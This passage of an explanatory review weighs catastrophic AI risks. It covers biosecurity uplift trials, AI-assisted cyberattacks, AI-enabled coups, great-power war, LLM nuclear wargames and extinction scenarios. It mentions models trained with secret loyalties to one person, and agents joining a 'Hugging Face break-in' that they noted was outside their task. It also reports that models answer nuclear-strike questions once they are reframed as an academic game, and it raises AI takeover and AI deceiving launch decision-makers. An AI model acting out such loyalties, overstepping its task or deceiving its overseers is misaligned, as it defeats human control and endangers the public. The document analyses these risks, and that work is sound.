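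The trial's main weakness now is its age. Developers' own assessments cover newer models, but their trials tend to be small. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a trial in which 20 novices planned on paper how to reconstruct a virus. Ten used a new model called Beam and ten used an existing one, Kimi K3. The report concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. No group worked without AI, so that conclusion rests on how experts scored the plans, and the report acknowledges that one outlier and the small sample limit what it can infer. The design is better suited to testing whether releasing Beam would add anything to what Kimi K3 already provides.

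Newer assessments are not limited to novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests of how much biology OpenAI's model can do by itself. One test, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, measures how well the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. Another measures how much of a simulated laboratory project it can carry out alone, again with harmless organisms.

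The first people to gain a dangerous ability through AI may be scientists who already have most of it. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill the gaps in their knowledge. In a trial by Anthropic, biologists with PhDs wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. They scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of the plans was fully viable. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases of real use that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported work on biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them. Dual-use research looks much the same whatever the motive, so the cases don't establish that anyone meant harm.

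### Are skill and materials still the bottleneck?

The usual objection is that finding information was never the hard part. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes experimental skill and tacit knowledge, which people gain only by doing the work, as significant barriers for non-experts. An attacker would also need materials and a place to work. Hong and colleagues gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory, so even their 5% to 7% overstates what the same people could have done in secret.

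Better knowledge can substantially raise a group's chance of success even if other barriers remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 10% chance of making a sound plan, a 5% chance of doing the laboratory work and a 10% chance of getting the materials. If the three are independent, its overall chance is 1 in 2,000. If AI raises the chance of a sound plan to 50%, the overall chance rises fivefold to 1 in 400, though the other barriers still keep it low.

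The objection is much stronger if the steps aren't independent. If nearly everyone who could do the laboratory work is a trained biologist who could have made the plan without AI, then AI's help with planning goes almost entirely to people who will fail in the laboratory, and the overall chance of success barely changes. The strength of the objection therefore depends mainly on how many people have the laboratory skills but not the knowledge to plan, and on whether AI can also help with the laboratory work.

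Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the skill barrier is lower than commonly believed. They say the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so security professionals rely too much on attackers being inexperienced. Hong and colleagues' trial offers some support, since more than half of the group without AI managed to grow cells in culture, a task thought to be hard without a mentor.

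The AI may also have caused some of the difficulty. SecureBio and RAND reviewed the trial's transcripts, and *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and that 2026 models give more accurate advice. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, repeating the trial today could produce a very different result. Machines might also take over some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench*, an older OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled pieces of DNA.

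These replies are fairly convincing about skill, but they apply much less to materials, which Hong and colleagues deliberately left out of their trial. Better advice might help someone acquire materials, or suppliers' checks might stop them regardless, and no public trial settles which. For now, the evidence supports a modest uplift for novices from models more than a year old. The uplift for novices from current models, and for experts, remains uncertain.

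### Cyberattacks have become cheaper, and then more capable

Evidence on cyberattacks comes from real victims as well as from tests. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also found it more capable than earlier models, with the largest improvement on simulated attacks with many stages (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*).

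Some security specialists thought fears of hacking with Anthropic's Mythos model were overstated. But one person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that Mythos Preview found more flaws than earlier models did, even with less careful instructions. This could lead to more attempted attacks, because relatively few people can write careful instructions.

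In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished between finding a software flaw and exploiting it, because an attacker needs to do both. To measure exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

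It was less clear how much Mythos Preview helped with finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. When the maintainers of curl, one of the world's most heavily checked pieces of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw. Epoch AI concluded that the model's capabilities were more than hype, and that wide access would force companies to repair flaws much faster or suffer many more successful attacks.

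For some months the increase in attacks didn't come. In late September software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). Officials still hadn't seen one on 3 November (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). On 24 November the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

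The details of that warning fit the model of more attempts at a similar level of skill. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining hacking software, originally built for testing a client's defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Johnson (2026) gives an example from the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and told an AI agent to find a way in, with hardly any guidance, and the agent did so in 90 minutes.

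A week later AISI published a result that fits less well with the idea that AI only raises the number of attempts. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberate weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never did. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models worked out new techniques when they got stuck. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168.

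The test had important caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections, nobody defended the network during the attack, and an accidental misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Zorz also notes that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Even so, the NCSC responded with a post whose title, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), is much more urgent than its warning from the week before.

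The two findings don't really conflict, because in November the NCSC was describing what criminals do with cheap models, while AISI was measuring what the best closed models can do with their safeguards off. If cheap models catch up, criminals may succeed in a larger share of their attacks as well as attempting more of them. Even then, most attacks would fall far short of a catastrophe. To kill on that scale, a cyberattack would probably have to disable power or water across many countries for a long time, or set off something worse, such as a war.

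### When defence gains more than attack

An AI that finds flaws in software can help attackers exploit them and defenders repair them. Which side benefits more depends on how quickly each can act on what it learns.

To take another example with invented numbers, suppose attackers and defenders discover a flaw on the same day. Attackers need 40 days to turn it into a working attack. Defenders need 10 days to write a repair and another 20 to test and install it everywhere, so they finish with 10 days to spare. Now suppose AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days and the time to write a repair to 1 day, but testing and installing still takes 20. The defenders finish on day 21, after the attackers have had 19 days to use their attack. AI has sped up both sides, but the defenders fall behind because it hasn't shortened their slowest step.

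According to Martin's September summary, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that an attacking program can tell whether it has succeeded, whereas defence often has no clear signal of success. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a failed repair can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Defenders therefore need a human to weigh each action and answer for it. Widespread repairs of AI-discovered flaws appear to have already contributed to outages mentioned in Johnson's article.

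Over a longer period, the balance could favour defence. If AI helps programmers remove flaws faster than they write new ones, attackers will eventually have fewer to exploit. The curl result, which Epoch AI used to question how large an advance Mythos Preview was, is encouraging for defenders, since thorough checking may have left few flaws to find. Johnson reports that Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush. Current AI-driven attacks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

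Defence therefore gains more when defenders get strong models first and can install repairs quickly. In the example above, a head start of 19 days would close the window. Project Glasswing was an attempt to give defenders such a head start. A head start helps less in biology, because vaccines take longer to make and distribute than software updates.

Open-weight models limit how long any head start lasts, and they stop developers from seeing what users are doing. Anthropic could block the five biology cases only because the scientists were using a model it ran itself. CrowdStrike's Eric Loui told CYBERWARCON, a hacker conference, that attackers were getting good results from older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. But open models also let small organisations check their own software cheaply and privately. Epoch AI cites a startup's claim that even some small open models can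 recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview.

Developers often justify a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available, as in the comparison between Beam and Kimi K3. This is reasonable for any single release, but small increases can compound over a series of them. If each new model is only 20% more helpful to an attacker than the last, each looks nearly harmless by comparison, but after ten releases attackers have about six times as much help as at the start.

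### How a coup could do without people

Every ruler so far has needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and sometimes they have refused. When hardliners tried to seize control of the Soviet Union in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing the people who might refuse.

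Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders and officials to cooperate, and each has an 80% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1%. If obedient AI replaces 15 of them, only five people can refuse, and the chance rises to 33%. In reality, people watch what others do before they commit, so a coup can succeed or fail very suddenly. But a coup that needs fewer people has fewer ways to fail and fewer people who might leak the plan.

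Davidson and colleagues identify three features of advanced AI that would make a coup easier:

- An AI workforce could be loyal to one leader alone. A head of state might insist that military systems obey the president personally, with no exception for illegal orders.
- AI could have secret loyalties. Someone inside a developer might train a model to serve them covertly, and every ministry or army that later adopted the model would be adopting the loyalty as well.
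- A few people could have exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Executives at a company with a large lead might have far better help with planning, hacking and weapons design than the government that is supposed to regulate them.

*AI-enabled coups*, a summary from Forethought, where Tom Davidson works, identifies leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and says that established democracies are not immune. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) covers three routes they could take. They could turn an existing military against the state, build a private force of AI-controlled weapons, or win an election and then use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. The last seems easiest to imagine, since elected leaders have often weakened courts and the press without AI.

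There is much less evidence about AI-enabled coups than about biology or hacking. Nobody has staged one, and the argument concerns systems that surpass top human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking. Soldiers and police also do physical work that today's AI can't take over. Exclusive access looks unlikely for now, because several companies have models of similar strength and open-weight models are only some months behind. It would become a more serious concern if one company used AI to speed up its own research and pulled far ahead.

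The argument also depends on AI obeying, and developers could train it to refuse illegal orders. In some ways a model that reliably refused would be a better safeguard than soldiers are, since a plotter couldn't bribe it or threaten its family. But copies of one model might fill posts that thousands of different people used to hold, and whoever controlled its training could remove the refusal from all of them at once. The Hugging Face break-in also gives reason to doubt that such refusals would be firm, since many agents joined it after noting that it was outside their task.

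AI could also make a successful coup last. Dictatorships usually end when the ruler dies, supporters defect, the population rises up or a foreign power intervenes. AI systems that did the work of officials and police would have no reason to defect unless someone had given them one, and they could watch the whole population for signs of revolt. They could also keep enforcing a ruler's instructions after the ruler's death. A regime that controlled the entire world would have no foreign enemies. A seizure of power could therefore lead to lock-in, but only if the AI stayed loyal for generations, and nobody knows from experience whether it would.

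### Misuse or a fourth pathway?

If intent is the test, an AI-enabled coup is clearly misuse, because a person wants the outcome and the AI helps bring it about. Amodei separates coups from terrorism, which is useful because restricting AI access to a trusted few hinders terrorists but creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues worry about.

Secret loyalties also make misuse harder to distinguish from misalignment. A model that secretly serves one executive has a goal that its users and nearly all its developers did not intend. From the outside, it would look just like a model that had picked up a strange goal by accident, and the same tests might catch both. But a human planted the secret loyalty and may be working to hide it.

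It seems best to keep seizures of power within misuse but to estimate them separately from destruction. Treating them as a fourth pathway would also be fine, as long as nobody counted the same coup under two headings. Quoting a single figure for "misuse" that covers only terrorists would be a mistake. The model of attempts, success and severity also has to change for seizures of power. Few people could attempt a coup, but those who could tend to have money, staff and time, and the severity depends much more on how long they rule than on how many people die on the first day.

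### Rule by a few people, or rule by AI?

People who want to prevent both coups and loss of control sometimes have to decide which matters more, and that depends partly on which outcome would be worse.

The case for preferring a human ruler to an AI is that even a selfish dictator probably enjoys company, art and being admired, and would want other people around. With the resources of a whole civilisation, a dictator who cared only slightly about others could make billions of lives comfortable while giving up very little. An AI whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would have no such reason to leave anything for anyone.

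On the other hand, an indifferent AI would have no desire for torture, revenge or forced worship, whereas some human rulers have enjoyed cruelty for its own sake. Ruthless people are also more likely to win a coup. And if Amodei is right that models absorb humanlike motivations from the text they learn from, an AI that took over might have values closer to ours than those of an AI that only wants to calculate digits of pi.

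The comparison therefore depends on guesses about how bad the worst human rulers would be and how alien a misaligned AI's goals would be. Someone who thinks a coup would most likely produce a fairly ordinary autocrat, and that a misaligned AI would pursue nothing humans value, should prefer the autocrat. A substantial chance of a sadist ruling forever could reverse that preference.

The risk of a person using AI to seize power also overlaps with the risk of misaligned AI taking over. A plotter who replaces soldiers and officials with AI removes the people who could have helped to switch the AI off. If the AI turns out to be misaligned, the new ruler may already have removed most of the obstacles to an AI takeover.

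## How could AI lead to war between great powers?

Great powers could go to war over AI even if every system did what its owner wanted. A state might attack because it expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI, or because AI threatens the state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Leaders might also have too little time to catch a false alarm, or misjudge how far ahead a rival is. These causes would probably mix in practice, but they depend on different facts.

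### How often great powers fight

Great powers fought each other in at least seven wars between 1848 and 1945, or about once every 14 years. The last full-scale war between great powers was the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other until 1953.

The evidence that war has declined is stronger for great-power wars than for world wars. If great-power wars still began at random at the old rate of about one every 14 years, a gap of 73 years would have a probability of only about 0.5% (*e* to the power of −73/14), so the rate has probably fallen. There were only two world wars in the 130 years up to 1945, and at that rate a gap of 81 years would happen more than a quarter of the time.

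The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for a decline in war in his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. In 2018, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset modelled wars between states since 1823 and calculated that the postwar peace would have to last at least another century to count as a statistically significant change. AI may not affect this peace much if it depends on trade or changed attitudes, but could endanger it if it depends on nuclear deterrence, which AI could undermine.

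Nobody knows whether AI will raise or lower the risk of war. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that, on a very broad view, a tenfold fall might be about as likely as a tenfold rise. The average of those two outcomes is about five times today's risk. But the factor of ten is a guess, and with a factor of two the average is only 1.25 times today's risk.

### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

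War destroys things that both sides want, so there is nearly always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon tried to explain why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One of his explanations is the commitment problem, in which such a settlement exists but one side can't bind itself to keep it.

Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 1 to each of them. One has a 50% chance of winning a war today, but only a 10% chance once its rival achieves a breakthrough in AI. War costs each side 0.1, whoever wins. (All these numbers are made up.)

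| | State losing ground | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| War after the breakthrough | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Even split that both sides keep | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After the breakthrough, the rival could expect 0.8 from a war, so it would concede at most 0.2. The other state can get 0.4 by fighting now. Both would do better with a lasting even split, but the rival would have no reason to honour it after the breakthrough, and no court could force it to. Attacking now therefore looks rational, although the war destroys 0.2 that the two states could have shared.

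The state losing ground fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it doesn't believe that its rival is greedy or will ever attack. In 1914, German leaders worried that Russia's growing army would let it push harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised not to, but everyone could see that nothing would hold it to the promise once it was stronger. Fearon doesn't think this problem caused the First World War by itself, but it made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

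The example leaves out several things that could make war less attractive:

- War between nuclear powers could cost far more than a tenth of the stake. With these odds, the case for attacking disappears once war costs each side more than 0.2.
- The breakthrough might never come. If the even split would survive without it, the state should attack only if it puts the chance of a breakthrough above one in three.
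- The rival could make concessions in advance. If at least a quarter of the stake's value falls before the breakthrough, the rival can keep the peace by handing over all of that part now.
- An attack might not work. The example assumes that war settles the dispute for good, but bombing data centres might only delay the rival by a year or two.

Some beliefs about AI would weaken these reasons for restraint. A state that thinks its survival is at stake will accept much greater losses. Concessions made before the breakthrough also lose their value if it is close and its effects are permanent, because almost everything worth having then comes afterwards. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* adds that states normally keep treaties partly because others can punish them for cheating. A state with a decisive advantage would no longer have to fear punishment, and the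 post estimates a more than 50% chance that the first state to build superintelligence would gain such an advantage.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the reason people give for wanting their country to win the race to superintelligence is also a reason not to race. They think superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, and rivals know it, those rivals have a good reason to attack before the race is over.

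*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. A promise backed by America's reputation might not be enough, since the gains from breaking it could be enormous and later leaders might not share the intentions of those who made it. However, a real adversary would be unsure whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would abuse one. In the example above, the state attacks only if it puts the danger above one in three, so even imperfect reassurance could prevent an attack.

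Historical evidence on preventive war is mixed. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But the United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly. That case is closer to the AI scenario, because the bomb was also a new technology that promised an enormous advantage.

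In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that preventive war is unlikely, but that a country is more likely to start one to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Karl Mueller gives some reasons to doubt that such a war would happen in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. China's leaders might be content to let American companies build the technology first, then steal or copy it and put it to better use. They might also doubt that the US government could control what a private American laboratory had built.

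A preventive attack also doesn't have to start as a war. Mueller's list of methods includes missile strikes, cyberattacks, assassinations and quiet sabotage, which some strategists recommend as a deliberate policy. An attacker might choose a quieter method because the victim would struggle to prove who was responsible, but the victim might then guess who did it and retaliate.

### Can AI find hidden nuclear weapons?

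To prevent retaliation, a first strike would have to destroy all of a rival's hidden submarines and mobile launchers. AI might make that possible by combining data from satellites, drones and underwater sensors to locate them all at once.

Fearon (1995) compares states that are tempted to strike first to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to. Suppose, as before, that war does each state harm equal to 0.1 of the stake. Then no settlement will hold if striking first, rather than second, raises a state's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages rarely cause war by themselves. More often they shrink the range of settlements that both sides would keep, which makes other disputes harder to resolve. Powell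 (2006) argues that preventive war and pre-emptive attacks have the same basic cause, because in both a state expects to lose power and can't trust its rival not to exploit the loss.

In a 2025 essay for the RAND collection, Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming strike reliable. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at nearly the same moment, which would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse as a whole. For example, suppose a country has 50 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 60% chance of destroying all 50. To raise that to 95%, it needs a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher. In reality the chances would not be independent, since one unexpected flaw in the attacker's sensors could save many launchers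 at once, and the attacker couldn't know beforehand whether such a flaw existed.

The defender can also adapt, often cheaply. Fearon's suggestions include decoys, disconnecting command systems from outside networks, and moving missile submarines into large lakes such as Superior or Baikal if the oceans ever become transparent. He draws on RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argued in a 2023 book that combining so much uncertain sensor data may be computationally intractable for any machine. AI should help with deception as well as detection. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), treats "hiding versus finding" as one of the four competitions and recommends that the US military use AI for deception, among other uses.

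These arguments are persuasive about a planned strike against a large, well-hidden arsenal, but less reassuring for a country with a few dozen launchers and no submarines. They also rest mostly on engineering and computer science, because governments keep their real ability to track submarines secret.

States can fear a disarming strike even when one isn't possible. According to a RAND report quoted in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), a tracking system needs only to look capable to be destabilising, and one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does. Geist, who co-authored the research, told the World Economic Forum (2018) that new AI capabilities might make people think they would lose the war if they hesitated. His remark is about what frightened leaders believe in a crisis.

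Fearon also thinks mutual fear in a severe crisis would be a bigger danger than a premeditated strike. The countermeasures carry their own risks. Russia's concern about American missile defences seems to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a warhead across an ocean by itself. Other ways of guaranteeing retaliation, such as hiding bombs inside the rival's country, would make accidents or theft more likely.

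### Less time to catch a mistake

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to think, and he correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

Suppose, again with made-up figures, that a warning system produces one serious false alarm a year. Officers with 15 minutes to check fail to recognize one false alarm in 1,000, while officers with 5 minutes fail to recognize one in 100. Shortening the time would then raise the yearly chance of acting on a false alarm from 0.1% to 1%, even if the machines were just as reliable. Better AI could also reduce the danger by producing fewer false alarms or checking them faster.

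AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that leaders having less time to decide is a much more realistic danger than AI having the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and decide how to respond. New hypersonic missiles use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so the target may detect them with fewer than ten minutes left. The essay also argues that no leader, democratic or authoritarian, would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine. In a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from China's military, none involved nuclear decisions.

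Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure. The Soviet Union built a system called the "dead hand" to help launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead, and a weak state that fears losing its arsenal might want something similar. A human who keeps formal control may also rely too heavily on a machine's assessment, which is a particular problem if an adversary has learned to manipulate the machine. This overreliance seems the more likely form of delegation. For example, a president who refuses to let AI launch weapons could still rely entirely on AI summaries to understand the crisis.

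Mueller considers the historical evidence strong that wars do not start by accident, because some leader always decides to fight. But most of that evidence comes from a time when an error took days to lead to war. And a leader who ordered a launch because of a false alarm would still be making a deliberate decision, but one based on a machine's mistake.

### What language models do in simulated crises

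If leaders ask AI for advice in a crisis, its recommendations matter. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose from a list of 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear actions had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

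In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. AI Frontiers overstates this when it says models reached for the trigger "95% of the time", because games lasted almost 16 turns on average and a single strike was enough to count. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had chosen slightly less extreme actions. Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, and no model ever chose any of them. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of the nuclear actions.

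In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost all four of its games against the other models. When it knew the game would end on a fixed turn, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, because no scenario was run both with and without one.

The rules also encouraged aggression. Each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. A model could therefore improve its chance of winning by continuing to escalate, and millions of simulated deaths carried no direct penalty. The descriptions of the leaders recalled Kennedy and Khrushchev, and one scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and the models he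 tested are no longer current.

In other experiments, models' behavior depended heavily on the setup. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier wargames in which all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes nuclear. But in an earlier study by Payne, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models could negotiate, match the opponent or escalate, and they escalated only once in more than 700 decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a prompt, or just running it again, changed models' decisions. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refuse to answer when researchers ask directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in that study took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

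So these experiments can't be used to estimate the chance that AI would start a nuclear war. They are better evidence that a model's advice could be unreliable in a way its users wouldn't notice. A model that seemed sensible in peacetime exercises might change its advice when an official described the situation as urgent, as officials do in most crises.

### Misjudging who is ahead

Fearon's other main explanation for war is private information. States know more about their own strength than their rivals do, and they have reasons to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at about 50%. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced its strength, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it.

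If two states each think they have a 70% chance of winning a war, and each expects losses from fighting equal to 10% of the value of what they are disputing, each will reject any settlement that gives it less than 60%. No settlement can give both states 60%, so they fight, even though at least one of them must be wrong about its chances.

AI makes it easier for states to misjudge their relative military strength, because military AI is hard to assess. Satellites can photograph tanks and roughly measure data centres, but they can't show which algorithms are running inside. Even a government that knew exactly how good a rival's model was would have to guess what it could do in battle. Rendall and colleagues add that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its systems.

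Misperception can also set off the other mechanisms. In the 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had far more bombers, and later far more missiles, than the United States. AI Frontiers expects similar scares about AI, citing the alarm in the United States when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a better model than Americans had expected. A government might attack because it overestimates a rival's lead and wants to prevent an advantage the rival would never have gained, or it might underestimate the rival and refuse a compromise it should have accepted.

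Experts disagree about whether developing AI faster would reduce the danger. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before human-level AI arrives, when nobody knows what rivals have, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage argues that speed is the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends heavily on the race being open, but states that think they are racing for a decisive advantage have strong reasons to keep secrets.

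More openness could backfire too, if a state learned that its rival was further ahead than it had thought. But AI may also reduce misperception. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* criticizes most writing on AI and war for focusing on risks and neglecting how better analysis could help states bargain. Cyberattacks might also make leaders more cautious. Fearon suggests that a general who can't rule out that his systems have been hacked will be less confident about starting anything complicated.

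### How far the sceptics are right

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that one breakthrough would let a country dominate the world. Leads in AI have been short, and spies can shorten them further. When leads are short and hard to detect, a rival has less reason to gamble on a preventive war, because it will rarely be sure that it is about to suffer a permanent loss.

Nuclear weapons also limit how much a country can gain from a technological lead. Fearon's favourite example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population less than half the size of South Korea's. A powerful neighbour could once have conquered such a country, but a few nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike now make that far too dangerous. He compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side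 bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome of such a crisis can therefore prevail even if the other side has better technology.

Better ideas also need factories, supply lines and trained units before they can affect a war. If AI designed a much better drone swarm, people would still have to build the drones and reorganise an army to use them, which would involve thousands of small decisions and arguments. A rival could respond in that time. Fearon also guesses that better targeting would favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground to take territory.

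The argument about industry would weaken if AI and robots could build and run the factories themselves. The argument about deterrence is stronger, but it depends on leaders believing it. Patell and Guest also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, but they think fear of one could lead an adversary to attack.

Fearon's argument is also mainly about conquering nuclear-armed states, but a great-power war could begin over something smaller. He accepts that the first country to exploit AI on the battlefield might be able to seize territory that matters less to a nuclear rival than its own survival, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. China and the United States both care a great deal about Taiwan, which also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A government that thought AI would let it win quickly there with conventional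 weapons might start a war it expected to keep limited, then find its opponent willing to keep escalating.

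## Could any of the pathways kill everyone?

A nuclear war over Taiwan could kill more people than any event in history and still leave most of humanity alive. Extinction is much harder to cause than catastrophe because people are numerous, live in almost every climate and adapt when they see a threat coming. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave about 800,000. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. The pathogen would have to kill all but one in every two million people to leave only 4,000 alive.

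It also matters where the survivors live. Survival wouldn't be random, and remote communities, or those that closed their borders early, might escape almost intact. If one person in 10,000 did survive at random, a city of a million would have about a hundred survivors and most villages would have none, so many survivors might never find enough other people to start again.

Disease alone has rarely driven a species extinct. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, but the survivors' descendants still live there. Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. This is good evidence about natural pandemics but weaker evidence about a pathogen designed to kill as many people as possible.

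### What RAND found

In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, so one convincing scenario would refute it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. The three methods they examined were nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet.

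AI could cause a nuclear war if a government gave it a role in launch decisions, if it deceived the people who make those decisions, or if it took control of the weapons itself. But even launching all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would probably not cause human extinction. People are too dispersed for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. If the AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would still produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

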